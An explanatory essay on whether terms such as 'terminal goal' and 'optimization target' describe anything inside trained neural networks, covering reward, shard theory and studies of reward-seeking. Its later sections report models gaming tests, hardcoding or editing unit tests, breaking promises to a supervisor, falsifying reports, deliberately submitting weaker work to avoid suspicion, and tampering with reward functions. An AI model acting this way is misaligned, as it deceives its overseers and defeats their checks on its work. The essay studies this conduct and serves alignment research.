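# Do "utility function", "terminal goal" and "optimization target" refer to anything inside a trained neural network?

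## What the terms mean and what they could refer to

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence use "utility function", "terminal goal" and "optimization target" to mean whatever an AI system is trying to bring about. A common argument built on these terms is that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and that if those goals differ even slightly from what the designers meant, the systems will end up working against people. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called this the Misspecified Goal argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). In a comment below the essay, he accepted the argument provided that the AI has goals.

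Researchers disagree about whether neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, meet that condition. Nobody writes a goal into such a network. According to shard theory, training leaves a network with many heuristics that each apply in particular contexts, and no goal underneath them. Other researchers expect sufficiently capable networks to contain a goal, and still others treat goals as patterns in what a system does, whatever happens inside it. Judging between these views requires knowing what a network consists of, because that determines where a goal could be.

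### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as a picture or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple fixed function, and repeats these steps in each layer. The intermediate results are called activations. A policy network takes a description of a situation and outputs a probability for each available action. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a text.

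The weights start out random, and gradient descent improves them. Developers choose a loss L, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the rate at which the loss would rise if w rose a little, and the training program moves each weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over a great many examples. In reinforcement learning the score depends on what the network did: the program lets the network act, computes a number called the reward, and makes actions that earned high reward more probable in similar situations. The simplest version of the update is

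w ← w + η · R · ∂ log π(a|s)/∂w

where π(a|s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. R belongs to the training program's formula. It is ordinarily not among the network's inputs, and once training stops nobody needs to compute it at all. Alex Turner, one of shard theory's developers, rests much of his case about reward on this.

A goal could be found in a network's weights, its activations or its behaviour. The weights stay the same from one use to the next, while activations exist only while the network processes a particular input. Behaviour is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, including outputs for inputs that nobody has tried. The aim of winning at chess might be stored permanently in the weights, but the aim of booking a certain flight might exist only in the activations, after a user asks for it. Networks with different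 weights can also behave identically. For example, reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the arrangement of the weights but leaves every output the same.

### Utility functions

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent's choices as maximizing the expected value of that number. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two options. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. If it ranks one outcome between two others, some gamble on those two is as good to it as the middle one. Mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing does not change which of them it prefers. Such an agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of p(x) · u(x) over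 all outcomes x, where p(x) is the probability of x and u(x) is its utility.

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and is indifferent between a sure coffee and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. If we set the utility of tea at 1 and water at 0, the utility of coffee must be 0.7. We can work this out from the person's choices alone, even if they have never thought of drinks as having numbers.

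Decision theorists are usually careful not to treat a utility function as a description of how an agent decides. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, rational agents "merely act as if" they maximize expected utility. The theory assesses the results of a decision procedure and does not describe the procedure itself. A related theorem by Leonard Savage derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. These need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out, although inference to the best explanation seems to favour the view that they do. A person's reports of what she wants can support that inference. For a trained network, another plausible explanation is that a collection of habits happens to produce consistent choices. Some critics go further and claim that a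 utility function can fit any behaviour if outcomes are described finely enough.

### Ends, means and targets

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an AI assistant that cooks her more vegetables has mistaken an instrumental goal for a terminal one, and should look for a healthier ice cream instead.

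The same choice can serve a terminal goal or an instrumental one. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting over time, makes the difference exact. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function r, which gives each state a number for how good it is in itself. The value of a state, V, is the total reward that the best policy can expect starting from there, with each step's reward counted as the amount above or below the best long-run average. A terminal goal is a state with high reward. An instrumental goal can have zero or negative reward and still have high value because of the states it leads to.

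Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a "common state" with reward 0, where each step has a small chance of taking it to the instrumental goal, which has reward −1. From there it can stay put or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. If M is 100 and the wait in the common state averages a hundred steps, the best policy always moves on and earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step. With the value of the common state set at zero, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97 and the terminal goal about 99, so their values are almost equal even though their rewards are −1 and 100.

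Now suppose the training signal wrongly gives a twentieth of M, here 5 points, for each step at the instrumental goal. An agent that stays there collects 5 points a step, while one that moves on collects 105 points every 102 steps, just over 1 a step. The policy that maximizes the mistaken signal therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns −1 a step by the true reward, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment any fixed degree of blending between reward and value, however slight, has the same effect if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. They also prove that a common method of learning a reward function from human comparisons recovers value instead of reward, given unlimited comparisons between single steps by people who consider what comes next. They see the pattern in an earlier experiment with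 the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on its way to a key and stayed there.

All of this concerns r, which stands for the human's goals, and the proxy that designers put in its place, neither of which is inside a network. The distinction is exact because the modeller writes r down at the start. The theorems assume a policy that maximizes the proxy, but they don't cover how training would find that policy or what a network carrying it out would contain. Someone who has only the trained network doesn't have r. Calling one of the network's goals terminal therefore means claiming that the network has some counterpart of r, distinct from its counterpart of V.

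"Optimization target" is ambiguous because it means the quantity that a process increases, and a trained network involves two processes. The training algorithm increases reward by changing the network's weights. The finished network may increase some quantity by changing the world, and that quantity need not be reward. Biologists make a similar distinction when they explain why animals seem to have hardwired desires for food and play even though, as Marklund and colleagues note, these desires bear only indirectly on genetic fitness.

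### Candidates for "the AI's goal"

The phrase could refer to any of the following.

- The training signal, meaning the reward function or loss that the developers' program computed. This certainly exists, often as code that one can read, but it lies outside the network.
- An internal objective: a criterion represented inside the network, in its weights or its activations, by which it scores candidate plans or outcomes.
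- A pattern in behaviour. On this dispositional reading a system has goal G if it would bring about G from many starting points and past many obstacles, whatever its internals.
- Nothing. The system produces outputs, and the goal is only a gloss that observers put on them.

A small example shows how these differ. Two programs move one square at a time through a five-by-five grid with an exit in the top right corner. The first, the planner, has an up-to-date map. On each turn it finds the exit on the map, generates routes from its current square, scores them (shorter routes to the exit score higher) and takes the first step of the best one. The second is a table that lists a direction for each of the twenty-four squares other than the exit. Whoever made the table ran the planner once from each of those squares and copied down its first move, so the two programs make identical moves.

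If the goal is the training signal, then neither program has one, since nobody trained them. But another programmer could have produced the same twenty-four entries by reinforcement learning, with a reward at the exit. Her table would have a goal and the copied table would not, even though the two have identical entries and behave the same way in every situation. The training signal is a fact about a program's history, which may help someone guess the entries but adds nothing once they have them.

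If a goal is an internal objective, the planner has one in the line of code that scores routes. If a programmer edits that line to favour the centre square, the planner heads for the centre from wherever it starts. The table has no such line, so a programmer would have to rewrite its entries to redirect it.

Under the dispositional reading, the answer is less stable. Both programs reach the exit from all twenty-four squares, even if someone moves them to another square partway, so within that range they share the goal. If a wall blocks the route, the planner goes around it, while the table keeps pushing against it. If the exit moves to the bottom left corner, the table still heads for the top right. Whether the table has the goal of reaching the exit therefore depends on how wide a range of obstacles it must overcome, and the definition doesn't specify that range.

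The remaining view is that there is no goal. This fits the table fairly well, because someone who has listed its entries knows everything about the program, though "it heads for the exit" is still a useful summary. It does not fit the planner, because the line that scores outcomes is as real as any other part of that program.

The grid adapts an example from Shah, who compared two tic-tac-toe players. One uses minimax, a procedure that works through the possible continuations assuming the opponent also plays well, and the other looks up its moves in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax player then still plays perfectly, while the lookup player does very badly. Shah takes attributing a goal to a system to mean predicting what it will do in situations it has not encountered.

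Psychologists have run much the same test on animals. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then took the lever away and made the pellets repellent by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. When they returned the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, these rats pressed it less from the start, as the planner would have. Adams later varied the amount of training. Rats that had made a hundred rewarded presses cut back sharply after the pellets were made repellent, but rats that had made five hundred hardly changed. Their pressing had apparently become a habit, though it had looked the same during training. The online essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020) connects this contrast between habitual and goal-directed behaviour to Shah's two players.

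A real network is neither of the two programs. It cannot be a table, because covering every prompt of just twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 10⁹⁴ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But this doesn't show that the network scores plans. A program that solves simple mazes by following the right-hand wall can get out of mazes it has never encountered without having a map or comparing routes. Shah, replying to the 2020 essay, called such a program "somewhat goal-directed" and put goal-directedness on a continuous spectrum. He had already argued that search over actions is not necessary for goal-directedness, since humans often act on goals with no goal "baked into the brain". He had also argued that such search is not sufficient, since a program could search for actions whose names begin with the letter A.

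### Three separate complaints

People who object to talk of an AI's goals may mean different things, and the debate tends to shift between them. They may mean that a term such as "terminal goal" refers to nothing. Nineteenth-century astronomers explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by positing a planet, Vulcan, that did not exist. If "terminal goal" is like "Vulcan", an argument that starts from the AI's terminal goal relies on something that does not exist.

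A milder complaint is that the term refers to something other than what its users supposed. People once took shooting stars for stars. The term actually referred to burning grains of dust, but much of what people had observed about them remained true. Similarly, if "the AI's goal" turns out to refer to a cluster of dispositions that operate only in particular contexts, an argument about that goal must be restated in terms of those dispositions, and it may or may not still hold.

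Or the objection may be that the term, though it can work well in daily use, is too vague for the inferences people draw with it. "The table heads for the exit" is good enough to predict the table's next move, but not what happens when it reaches a wall. Arguments about AI risk rely on predictions of the second kind, such as that a system's goal would lead it to resist being switched off, even though it may never have been in that situation.

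The answer may also differ between the three terms. "Optimization target" plainly refers to something if it means the quantity that the training algorithm increases. "Utility function" easily refers to something if any description that fits the network's choices counts. "Terminal goal" has the strictest condition, because there must be a fact about which of the things it pursues a network would keep pursuing if they no longer led to anything else.

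## Whether a network trained by reward pursues reward

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning which actions maximize a numerical reward. Many researchers have inferred that a very capable system trained this way would pursue the reward itself, if necessary by seizing control of whatever produces it. Alex Turner argued against this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

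Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. In his example, the task is eating pizza, and a reward optimizer would take the reward and go without the pizza. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. Turner concedes in a footnote that most people would probably take the pleasure over the pizza too, unless they were really hungry.

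He predicts that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily". He thinks it is a mistake to read a reward function as a statement of goals, because a utility function measures how good an outcome is, whereas reward changes the network. In a December 2025 sequel, he singled out a point he had made throughout the earlier essay, that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the trained network's target.

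Someone can accept the point about definitions and still expect networks to seek reward. Olli Järviniemi, whose review ranked the essay among the best of its year, later clarified that he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely but don't follow automatically. He also complained that "maximizing reward" could mean several things. For example, a network might pursue a high number in the training computer's memory or the approval of whoever assigns the number, and in ordinary training the two coincide.

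Turner's definition of a reward optimizer also includes systems that his prediction doesn't rule out. For example, a system might seek high scores only because low scores would lead its developers to retrain it. It would value reward only as a means, but it might reliably choose reward over task completion, which would make it a reward optimizer.

### What reward does to the weights

Turner's claim about what reward is rests on the policy-gradient update, in which the training program multiplies the reward by the gradient of an action's log-probability. The smallest example is a policy with two actions and no input. It has two adjustable numbers, z₁ and z₂, called logits, and it gives the first action the probability

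π(1) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The program picks an action at random with these probabilities. Say it picks the first, and the reward is 1. The program then works out how the logarithm of π(1) depends on each logit. It rises with z₁ at a rate of 1 − π(1), which is 0.5, and falls with z₂ at a rate of π(2), also 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the changes are

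Δz₁ = 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.25

Δz₂ = 0.5 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.25

The first action's new probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62. If the program picks it again and the reward is again 1, the probability rises to about 0.71.

If the reward on the first step had been 2, both changes would have been twice as large and the probability would have risen to 0.73. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 0.38. The reward sets the size and direction of the step. In a large network, the program carries the same calculation back through the layers to every weight, and the network does not need to receive the reward.

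Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that the learner must want. Some researchers replied that they had known this arithmetic for years, and that the confusion came from treating similar phrases as interchangeable. The two-action policy shows how these phrases differ. After one update, it has been optimized for reward, because the program changed it in the direction of more reward. But it isn't optimal for reward, because it still picks the other action 38% of the time, and it isn't optimizing for reward, because it doesn't compare options.

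Turner thought experts made this mistake too. He reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, claimed in the slides for a talk that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers, and that Bengio disagreed with him when they spoke afterwards. One reader wondered whether the two meant different things, with Bengio describing what the training algorithm searches for and Turner describing what the trained policy does. Turner thought Bengio had meant the policy. Another commenter recommended always specifying "the algorithm's target" or "the policy's target", and disliked the essay's title because it implies that there is only one target.

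The arithmetic supports Turner's claim about what reward is, but he needed other arguments for his prediction, because whether a network comes to seek reward depends on what it computes during training. An update changes whichever weights most affect the probability of the chosen action. If part of the network's calculation estimates what will earn reward, the update can give that part more influence. The original essay said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022, because an update doesn't always work by strengthening what is already there.

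### Turner's case for expecting other goals

Turner imagines a robot that learns to put trash in a can, with a person pressing a button to deliver reward whenever it succeeds. At that moment the network is processing information about the trash, the can and its own arm, so the resulting updates strengthen the links between recognizing trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns how the button works. If it pressed the button itself, the reward would make it more likely to do so again. Turner asks why it would press the button in the first place, given that everything that has prompted it to act so far has been about trash.

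One answer is that the robot might have thought about reward while picking up trash early in training, and the updates might have strengthened those thoughts. Turner replied in 2022 that he saw no reason to single out reward, because if the room had blue walls, the robot might equally have thought about keeping them blue.

Turner withdrew this argument in the 2025 sequel. Language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, and some of that text is about AI systems and reward, so they already have the concept when the first reward arrives. Turner wrote that in 2022 he had mostly been thinking about robots with buttons and had not understood what pretraining would supply, though he had acknowledged in the original essay that he had not analysed pretrained models. The concession is large because the blue-wall reply relied on thoughts about reward seeming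 to need a special explanation, and pretraining provides one for language models.

Turner's argument about convergence theorems has held up better. These theorems prove that certain algorithms, under certain conditions, arrive at the policy that earns the most reward possible. Value iteration, one such algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry:

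V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and γ is a discount on later rewards, say 0.9. Staying at home for 1 point a step is worth 10 points in total. A reward of 1,000 that lies twenty steps away is worth 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122. Each round of updates extends the effect of that reward to states one step closer to home, so after about twenty rounds, setting off has a higher value in the table than staying. In Turner's version, the distant reward is a drug on the other side of the world. If the theorems applied to people, learning would compel them to travel there and take it.

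The theorems don't apply because their conditions don't hold. Value iteration requires a model of what every action does. Algorithms that learn from experience must keep trying every action in every state, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. Suppose a policy network could press a button worth 100 points, but gives that action a probability of one in a million. In 10,000 steps it has about a 1% chance of pressing the button once or more, and updates that favour its usual actions tend to make pressing it rarer. A policy that presses the button all day would earn the most reward, but training would probably never find it. However, a capable model might learn how the button works by reading about it, without first having to press it by accident.

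Another argument for reward-seeking is that training selects policies that get more reward, so it should produce policies that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes, but people generally do not aim to pass on their genes. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as seeking reward.

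This shows that selection alone doesn't imply reward-seeking, but the comparison with evolution is weaker for language models. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to turn into a goal, whereas a language model can have a concept of reward. When the grader makes mistakes, anticipating the grader can earn more reward than doing the task. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 tasks the grader rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one. A network that does every task correctly earns 950 points, while one that correctly anticipates the grader earns 1,000. Anticipating the grader also helps across different kinds of task, such as sonnets and mazes. Turner acknowledges in his essay that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-based thinking in this way. He adds that such training favours doing the tasks equally strongly, but that is true only while the grading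 is accurate.

Turner also expected agents to acquire other goals first and then guard them. A robot that already aims to clear trash can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, so it leaves the button alone. He thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason. Pope noted that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop others from changing its goals, but this would be power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. The argument works only if a network has fairly stable goals and can predict how training would change them, so it already assumes a good deal about whether networks have goals.

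A commenter on the essay objected that if everyone agrees capable agents will value reward as a means, that is some reason to think they could come to value it as an end, unless means and ends arise in very different ways. People often come to care about money or status for their own sake, and it isn't clear why a network would separate means from ends more neatly.

### Systems that plan, and systems that learn while running

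In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE (the simple update above) and a later refinement, PPO. "Model-free" means the training algorithm does not use a model of what actions lead to. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected that this leaves out the systems that matter most.

Their main example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through possible moves, and a neural network estimates how likely each position where the search stops is to lead to a win. Gwern argued that the whole system optimizes reward and that the network only saves time, since with enough search the actual results of games would replace its estimates. He also pointed out that such programs, when ahead, give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because the reward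 depends only on whether they win, not by how much. Turner replied that AlphaZero's choice of moves depends mostly on the network's estimates, which may track something that merely accompanied winning in training. He would call AlphaZero a reward optimizer if its choices depended mostly on search on the reward signal itself.

Each description fits part of a game. Near the end, the search reaches finished positions and scores them by the rules, but in the opening it depends almost entirely on the network. AlphaZero is also a poor test of Turner's definition because it can never choose between the reward and the win. The program awards the point by checking whether the game has been won.

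Gwern's other objection applies to the model-free methods that Turner's claim covers. In his example, a machine has two arms, and only the left one gives a high reward. A simple network with no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left arm. If training stops and the arms' rewards are then swapped, the network keeps pulling the left arm. A second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. It is trained by the same method, but the arms' rewards are swapped from time to time during training. When training stops and the rewards are swapped again, this network pulls the wrong arm a few times and then switches to the other, even though its weights are now fixed.

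The second network behaves as though it were weighing evidence. If the good arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%, each failure is four times as likely if the arms have swapped as if they haven't. If the odds of a swap start at 1 to 1,000, five failures in a row raise them to 1,024 to 1,000, just enough to favour switching. Training that uses no model can therefore produce a network that behaves as if it had one, and Turner's restriction applies only to the training.

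It is less clear that the second network pursues reward. It uses past rewards as evidence about which arm is better. Throughout its training, choosing the better arm tended to raise both the number in its input and the number in the update formula. To find out which of these three it pursues, someone would have to give it a way to change one without the others. Receiving reward as an input does remove one obstacle to reward-seeking. Language models are often in a similar position. A model that writes code may never receive its reward as a number, but it can read test results and error messages, which carry much the same information.

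### Gaming a task and seeking reward

By 2025 language models were cheating at programming tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He answered in the sequel that "reward hacking", the usual name for such behaviour, has covered two different things since Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the letter of a task in an unintended way, for instance by hardcoding the answers to the unit tests that check its code. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number, or by searching for whatever input gets the highest score from the model that grades it. Turner said that nearly everything observed so far was specification gaming, which the 2022 essay had not been about.

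The distinction holds up under his own definition. A model that hardcodes the answers gets reward without completing the task. If it could have written working code, that would have earned the reward too. If it could not, completing the task was not an option. In neither case did the model have to choose between reward and completing the task, which is the choice that identifies a reward optimizer. Järviniemi nevertheless cited the hacking of unit tests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as a real instance of reward-seeking. Turner agrees about what the model did but calls it cutting corners.

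Turner cited as direct evidence a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a version of Claude, step by step, from mild forms of gaming to editing its own reward function. The model made the edit in well under 1% of trials, as he would have predicted. But the training had never rewarded that edit, so we would also expect a low rate from a model that had not learned that tampering increases reward. Turner noted that the experiment tests only interference with the reward mechanism. A system might seek reward without touching the mechanism, and he knew of no reliable way to test for this, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

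He was also wary of relying on chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a model writes that it should do something to get higher reward, it may mean only that it is trying to do well. It may also be imitating what its training text says about AI systems, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. Only a model that pursues reward for its own sake would conflict with his prediction.

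Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He thinks models already have the concept of reward, and that they may also absorb the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward and then act it out. He also thinks developers could easily produce a reward optimizer on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritize reward. He still predicts that one will not arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning, and he published two forecasts with conditions that would show he was wrong.

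The first forecast fails if a credible published result shows a system that, across diverse tasks, chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time. The behaviour must come from standard training, with no instruction to maximize reward, and the system must try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving whoever assigns them. The second forecast fails only if there is also evidence that the system was not simply acting out a stereotype, such as the same behaviour in a model that had never read about AI.

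These conditions are narrower than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which does not require tampering. A model that ignored its users whenever it could tell that the grader would reward something else might fit the definition without contradicting either forecast.

### What models do when they believe the grader disagrees

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They measured this by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and observing whether its behaviour changed too.

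Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may recognize a test and do whatever it thinks the testers hope to see. The researchers instead trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of a model learned from them that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer explicit loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared

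R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. The result is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the users. Setting the two against each other was necessary because models that learned about only one party's taste tended to assume that the others shared it.

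To check the measurement, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please OpenAI's leadership and one to please users. The measurement correctly identified the first two. It did less well with the third, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers suspect that the extra training had not fully overcome this.

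They then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose as reinforcement learning went on, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes. The rise was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

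In another test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards task completion | Believes grader rewards honesty |
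|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplies them by nearly seventy at the late one. The 87% figure is close to the late checkpoint's rate before that checkpoint had learned from any of the documents, which suggests that the model may already have been acting as though graders reward finishing the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

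The results also complicate Turner's separation of specification gaming from reward optimization. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train a version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated on programming tasks by editing the test files. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model by 86. In a similar comparison with Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the model also changed its coding style to suit the grader. Training that rewards gaming a task can apparently encourage a model to seek reward, even if the two behaviours are different.

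Højmark and colleagues caution that the trend comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and that the extra training on documents may have had unintended effects. But the results make it unlikely that "reward" in a model's written reasoning is only a loose way of speaking, one of Turner's alternative explanations, because changing the model's beliefs about the grader changed what it did. The models may still be acting out a stereotype, but all the checkpoints shared the same pretraining, so reinforcement learning must at least have strengthened whatever pretraining had supplied.

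Neither the style test nor the promise test offers the choice in Turner's definition. The model can solve the programming problem in either style, and the grader who approves of broken promises does so because they get the task done. One transcript, which the researchers picked by hand, comes closer. A user asks for an odd number, but the model notices information showing that the grader rewards even ones and gives an even number. Across the researchers' evaluations of this type, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts. This does not contradict Turner's forecasts, because the rate is well below his 70% and giving an even number does not interfere with the reward signal. But the rate is higher than one would expect if reward had no influence on what the model pursued.

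Højmark and colleagues also collect observations of other developers' models. According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This fits a concern with approval better than a wish for the highest score. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

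None of this establishes whether any model values reward for its own sake. A model that wants approval as an end and one that wants it to avoid retraining will both do what the grader rewards, and the belief-changing method does not distinguish them. They should behave differently once the grader loses its power over the model, because only the first would still have a reason to please it. A test of this would have to convince the model that the grader's verdict no longer had consequences, without suggesting that someone else was watching.

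## The view that networks have heuristics and no underlying goal

A test like this assumes that a model has a terminal goal, and that approval is either that goal or a means to it. Some researchers doubt that trained networks contain such goals.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the best-known version of this view, shard theory, in a series of essays in 2022. They presented it first as an account of how people come to value things, and expected much of it to apply to networks trained by reinforcement learning. A shard is a learned computation that influences decisions in contexts like those in which reward strengthened it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts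 that led to the smile, and those thoughts then influence what the person does in similar company. Shards include more than people usually mean by values. Pope and Turner speak of a donut shard, for example, though few people would list donuts among their values.

### How a baby comes to seek juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby moves more or less at random. When one movement happens to bring juice to its mouth, the sugar sets off an innate reward circuit, and the brain strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand. The baby develops a simple reflex to grab a juice pouch and drink when it sees one in front of it. The reflex does nothing when no pouch is in view.

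Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and feel next, which gives it a rough model of the room. If the pouch is behind the baby and the baby happens to turn round, seeing the pouch triggers the old reflex and the baby drinks. The reward strengthens grabbing, and it also strengthens turning round in situations where the baby's model places juice behind it. After enough of these episodes, the baby's belief that there is juice behind it is sufficient to start the whole sequence.

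Crude planning develops in the same way. The brain can already predict what a movement will bring into view, so a rule such as "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it" needs little new machinery. Reward strengthens the rule whenever it works. The juice shard is the whole collection of these computations, from the first reflex to the planning rule. Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one.

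*Shard Theory* (2022), an overview from a training programme for alignment researchers, explains why this process should produce many shards. An innate reward circuit cannot identify which computation led to a lollipop. It might simply strengthen whatever became active in the last thirty seconds. This would strengthen a response to round red things, a habit of crying until an adult brings a sweet, and anything else that tends to come before sugar. Random twitches would be strengthened a little too, but they don't precede reward reliably enough for the effect to last.

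Gradient descent assigns credit more precisely, but it can't separate features that always occur together, such as the goal and the red object in Turner's example. We should therefore expect a trained network to learn several proxies for whatever its developers rewarded.

### How shards bid

Shard theorists say that shards "bid" for actions. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a critical summary from the same training programme, describes what this could mean in a policy network. Each shard that the situation activates adds something to the logits of the actions it favours, and the last layer adds up these contributions and converts the totals into probabilities:

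π(a|s) = exp(b₁(a, s) + b₂(a, s) + …) / Z

Here b₁ and b₂ are the shards' contributions to action a in situation s, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the baby can reach for the juice, turn to a friendly adult or stay put. When both the pouch and the adult are in view, the juice shard adds 2 to the logit for reaching, and a shard for company adds 1 to the logit for turning to the adult. The probabilities are then 67% for reaching, 24% for turning to the adult and 9% for staying put. If someone hides the pouch under a blanket, the juice shard adds nothing, and the probabilities become 21%, 58% and 21%. No part of this calculation compares the value of juice with the value of company.

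Neuroscientists describe decisions in some animals in similar terms. Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* explains how the lamprey, a jawless fish, decides what to do. Different regions of its brain specialize in different behaviours, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and send signals to a structure called the striatum. A nearby predator makes the signal for fleeing very strong. The striatum lets the strongest signal through to the muscles and blocks the rest.

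A baby that kept turning from the juice to the adult and back would get neither, so reinforcement should also favour sticking to a plan. Pope and Turner think that shards in more developed minds bid for whole plans, based on the outcomes the world model predicts for each, but they say much less about how this works. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* withholds judgment even on the simpler picture, in which separate computations add up in the last layer. It recommends looking inside policy networks to find out.

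According to the same summary, the definition of a shard probably doesn't predict anything. If an agent does something useless just before it gets a reward, training will probably strengthen that action too, but the action doesn't belong to a shard, because shards by definition consist of computations that helped bring about reward. The definition therefore classifies a network's computations without telling us which ones to expect. Turner himself has said that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake. It is more useful as a way of thinking, because it makes people ask which computation a given reward would strengthen.

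### Why a fixed utility function seems the wrong description

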